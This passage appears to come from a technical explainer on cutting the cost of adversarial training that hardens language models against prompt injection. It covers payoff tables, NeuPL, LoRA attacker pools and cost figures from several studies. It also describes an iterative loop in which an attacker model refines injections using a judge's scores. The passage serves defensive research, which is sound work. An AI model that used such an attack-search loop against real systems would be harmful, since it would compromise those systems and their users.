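A developer can save dialogues by measuring every entry roughly, then adding dialogues only for the models that receive positive weight in the solution. Plain requests do so much worse than the other two attacks against the defenders' equilibrium mixture that about 50 dialogues per entry are enough to rule them out. For a 16-by-16 table, a developer could start with 50 dialogues per entry, or 12,800 in total, and solve it. If three attackers and three defenders had positive weight, another 2,500 dialogues for each of their nine entries would bring the total to 35,300. That is fewer than the 51,200 in the first estimate, and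 the entries that determine the weights would be much more accurate. The rough measurements might select the wrong models, so the developer should solve the table again and run the extra dialogues for any model that newly receives positive weight.

The developer can fill in other entries from work already done. The last few thousand dialogues in a new defender's training show how well each attacker does against it, although the defender is still changing and rarely drawn attackers provide little data. In their work on simulated computer networks, Lanier and Vorobeychik store earlier evaluations and recalculate only those affected by a change. A red-team developer can likewise label each entry with the versions of the two models and measure it again only if one of them changes.

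#### Predicting missing entries

Rowland and colleagues suggest collaborative filtering as another approach, though they tested it only briefly. Online shops use it to predict a customer's rating of a product from other customers' ratings. Here it would predict an attacker's success against one defender from the rest of the table.

The simplest version gives each attacker and each defender one strength score. A 16-by-16 table then needs only 31 measured entries, provided they connect all the models. But these scores only rank the attackers and defenders, and they miss the specialisation that makes a solver useful.

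Giving each model more scores can capture specialists. A 16-by-16 table with three underlying patterns has 87 free numbers for its 256 entries, so in principle a developer could leave up to about two-thirds of the entries unmeasured. In practice, noise would require more measurements. An attack that works in a completely new way would be the hardest to predict, and its row is the one the developer most needs to measure.

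### Smaller and cheaper pools

A 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so 32 full copies take about 190 gigabytes. Ma and colleagues trained with LoRA adapters, which reduce this cost. An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At the paper's rank of 128, $B$ and $A$ together contain 1.05 million, or 6.25% as many. At that ratio, two starting models and 30 adapters take about as much space as four full models. Changing opponents during training means swapping an adapter instead of loading a new model. Adapters also make it easier to deploy an equilibrium mixture of several defenders, since the defenders can all run on one base model.

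Removing redundant attackers shrinks the payoff table and hardly changes the Nash value. If eight of 16 attackers are near-copies of the others, removing them halves the number of entries. A low Nash weight is a poor reason to remove an attacker, because a later defender may be weak against it, as D3 was against plain requests. A safer rule is to remove an attacker only if both its results and its messages closely match another's. The developer can keep the removed attacker's adapter on disk and test it again later.

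#### One network for the whole pool

PSRO normally trains each policy separately, so every new one has to learn the basics again. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) puts the whole pool into one network. The network takes mixing weights over the pool as an extra input and plays a best response to that mixture of opponents. All the policies keep training together, and what one learns can help the others.

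NeuPL can also avoid adding policies that contribute nothing. Suppose policy 5 is being trained as a best response to the Nash mixture of the first four. If it gets no weight in the Nash equilibrium of all five, that equilibrium is the same as before, so policy 6 would be trained against the same mixture as policy 5. The network takes that mixture as input, so the two policies would behave identically and amount to one policy. Training continues on policy 5 until it gets some weight in the equilibrium. In ordinary PSRO, by contrast, a developer has to guess when a policy has finished training and may add a half-trained one.

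NeuPL reduces the computation needed for the payoff table by training a second network to predict the result of any pairing from the value estimates that reinforcement learning already produces. It needs a shortcut like this because each update to the shared network can change every policy, and therefore every entry in the table.

Liu, Marris and colleagues report that NeuPL was more efficient than PSRO with Nash weights and found strategies that comparable methods missed for beating strong opponents. In simulated football, where skill matters more than style, it needed only a short sequence of policies. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a successor, Simplex-NeuPL, that also trains on randomly chosen mixtures so that one network can respond to any of them. With such a network, a developer could change the mixing weights without a new training run.

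These experiments used games and simulated bodies. A language model version would resemble a pool of styles, with one attacker given a description of the defenders it faces. This could avoid most of the repeated training, but an attacker that tends to settle on one trick might use it whatever the description.

### Measured costs in two studies

Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, timed PSRO on a game in which an attacker chooses a route through a city to a target and a defender tries to block it. On a map with 10,000 junctions, PSRO took about two weeks to train, while their own method, TSO, took four days. TSO has no pool and no payoff table. It updates one attacker and one defender directly, using a loss function designed to lead them towards an equilibrium.

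Zhuang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the large number of routes that PSRO had to sample. A second test, on a map with 16 junctions, also suggests that the payoff table added little to the running time. PSRO took 17 minutes with 400,000 training episodes and 88 minutes with 2 million, so its running time rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of episodes. TSO took 19 minutes for 2 million episodes and ended with an exploitability of 0.07, compared with 0.48 for PSRO. But the speed comparison may be unfair, because the published settings allow TSO up to four parallel processes for collecting data and PSRO only one. That could explain most of the gap in running time.

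After the two weeks of training, attackers still got past PSRO's defender more than 99% of the time, about as often as they got past a defender that chose roads at random. Against TSO's defender they succeeded between 68% and 75% of the time. A road map is a poor model of a conversation, but the result shows that PSRO can waste most of its training when its best responses are bad, and a more accurate payoff table would not have helped.

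Chen and colleagues recently called adversarial training of language models "extremely expensive" and considered training an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the defender "almost infeasible outside frontier industry labs". That seems too pessimistic for small models, since Ma and colleagues ran their experiments on eight A100 GPUs. It is more plausible for large defenders that carry out long tasks.

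Their cheaper alternative uses an existing language model as the attacker, without training it. For each training example, the attacker proposes eight injections, the current defender responds to each, and a judge scores the responses. The attacker uses the scores to revise its attempts. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the defender trains on the best injection found. Like latest-opponent training, this method needs neither a pool of models nor a payoff table. Training an 8-billion-parameter defender took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus fees for calling the attacker and judge through a commercial service.

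Chen and colleagues then reused the stored injections to train a 27-billion-parameter model, which took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours. They never ran the attacker against this larger model during training. Three kinds of adaptive attack not used in training succeeded against it 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for the same model trained with an earlier defence. Part of that improvement came from a better training objective, but the stored attacks were still useful for training a different model.

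Storing attacks as text therefore takes fewer resources than storing attackers. The developer can still use any of the weighting rules to choose how often to draw from each attacker's collection, without loading any attacker models. But stored messages can't adapt to the new defender. Many of the attacks that GPT-Red found for one defender failed against others, so a developer who relies on stored text still needs to run a live attacker occasionally.
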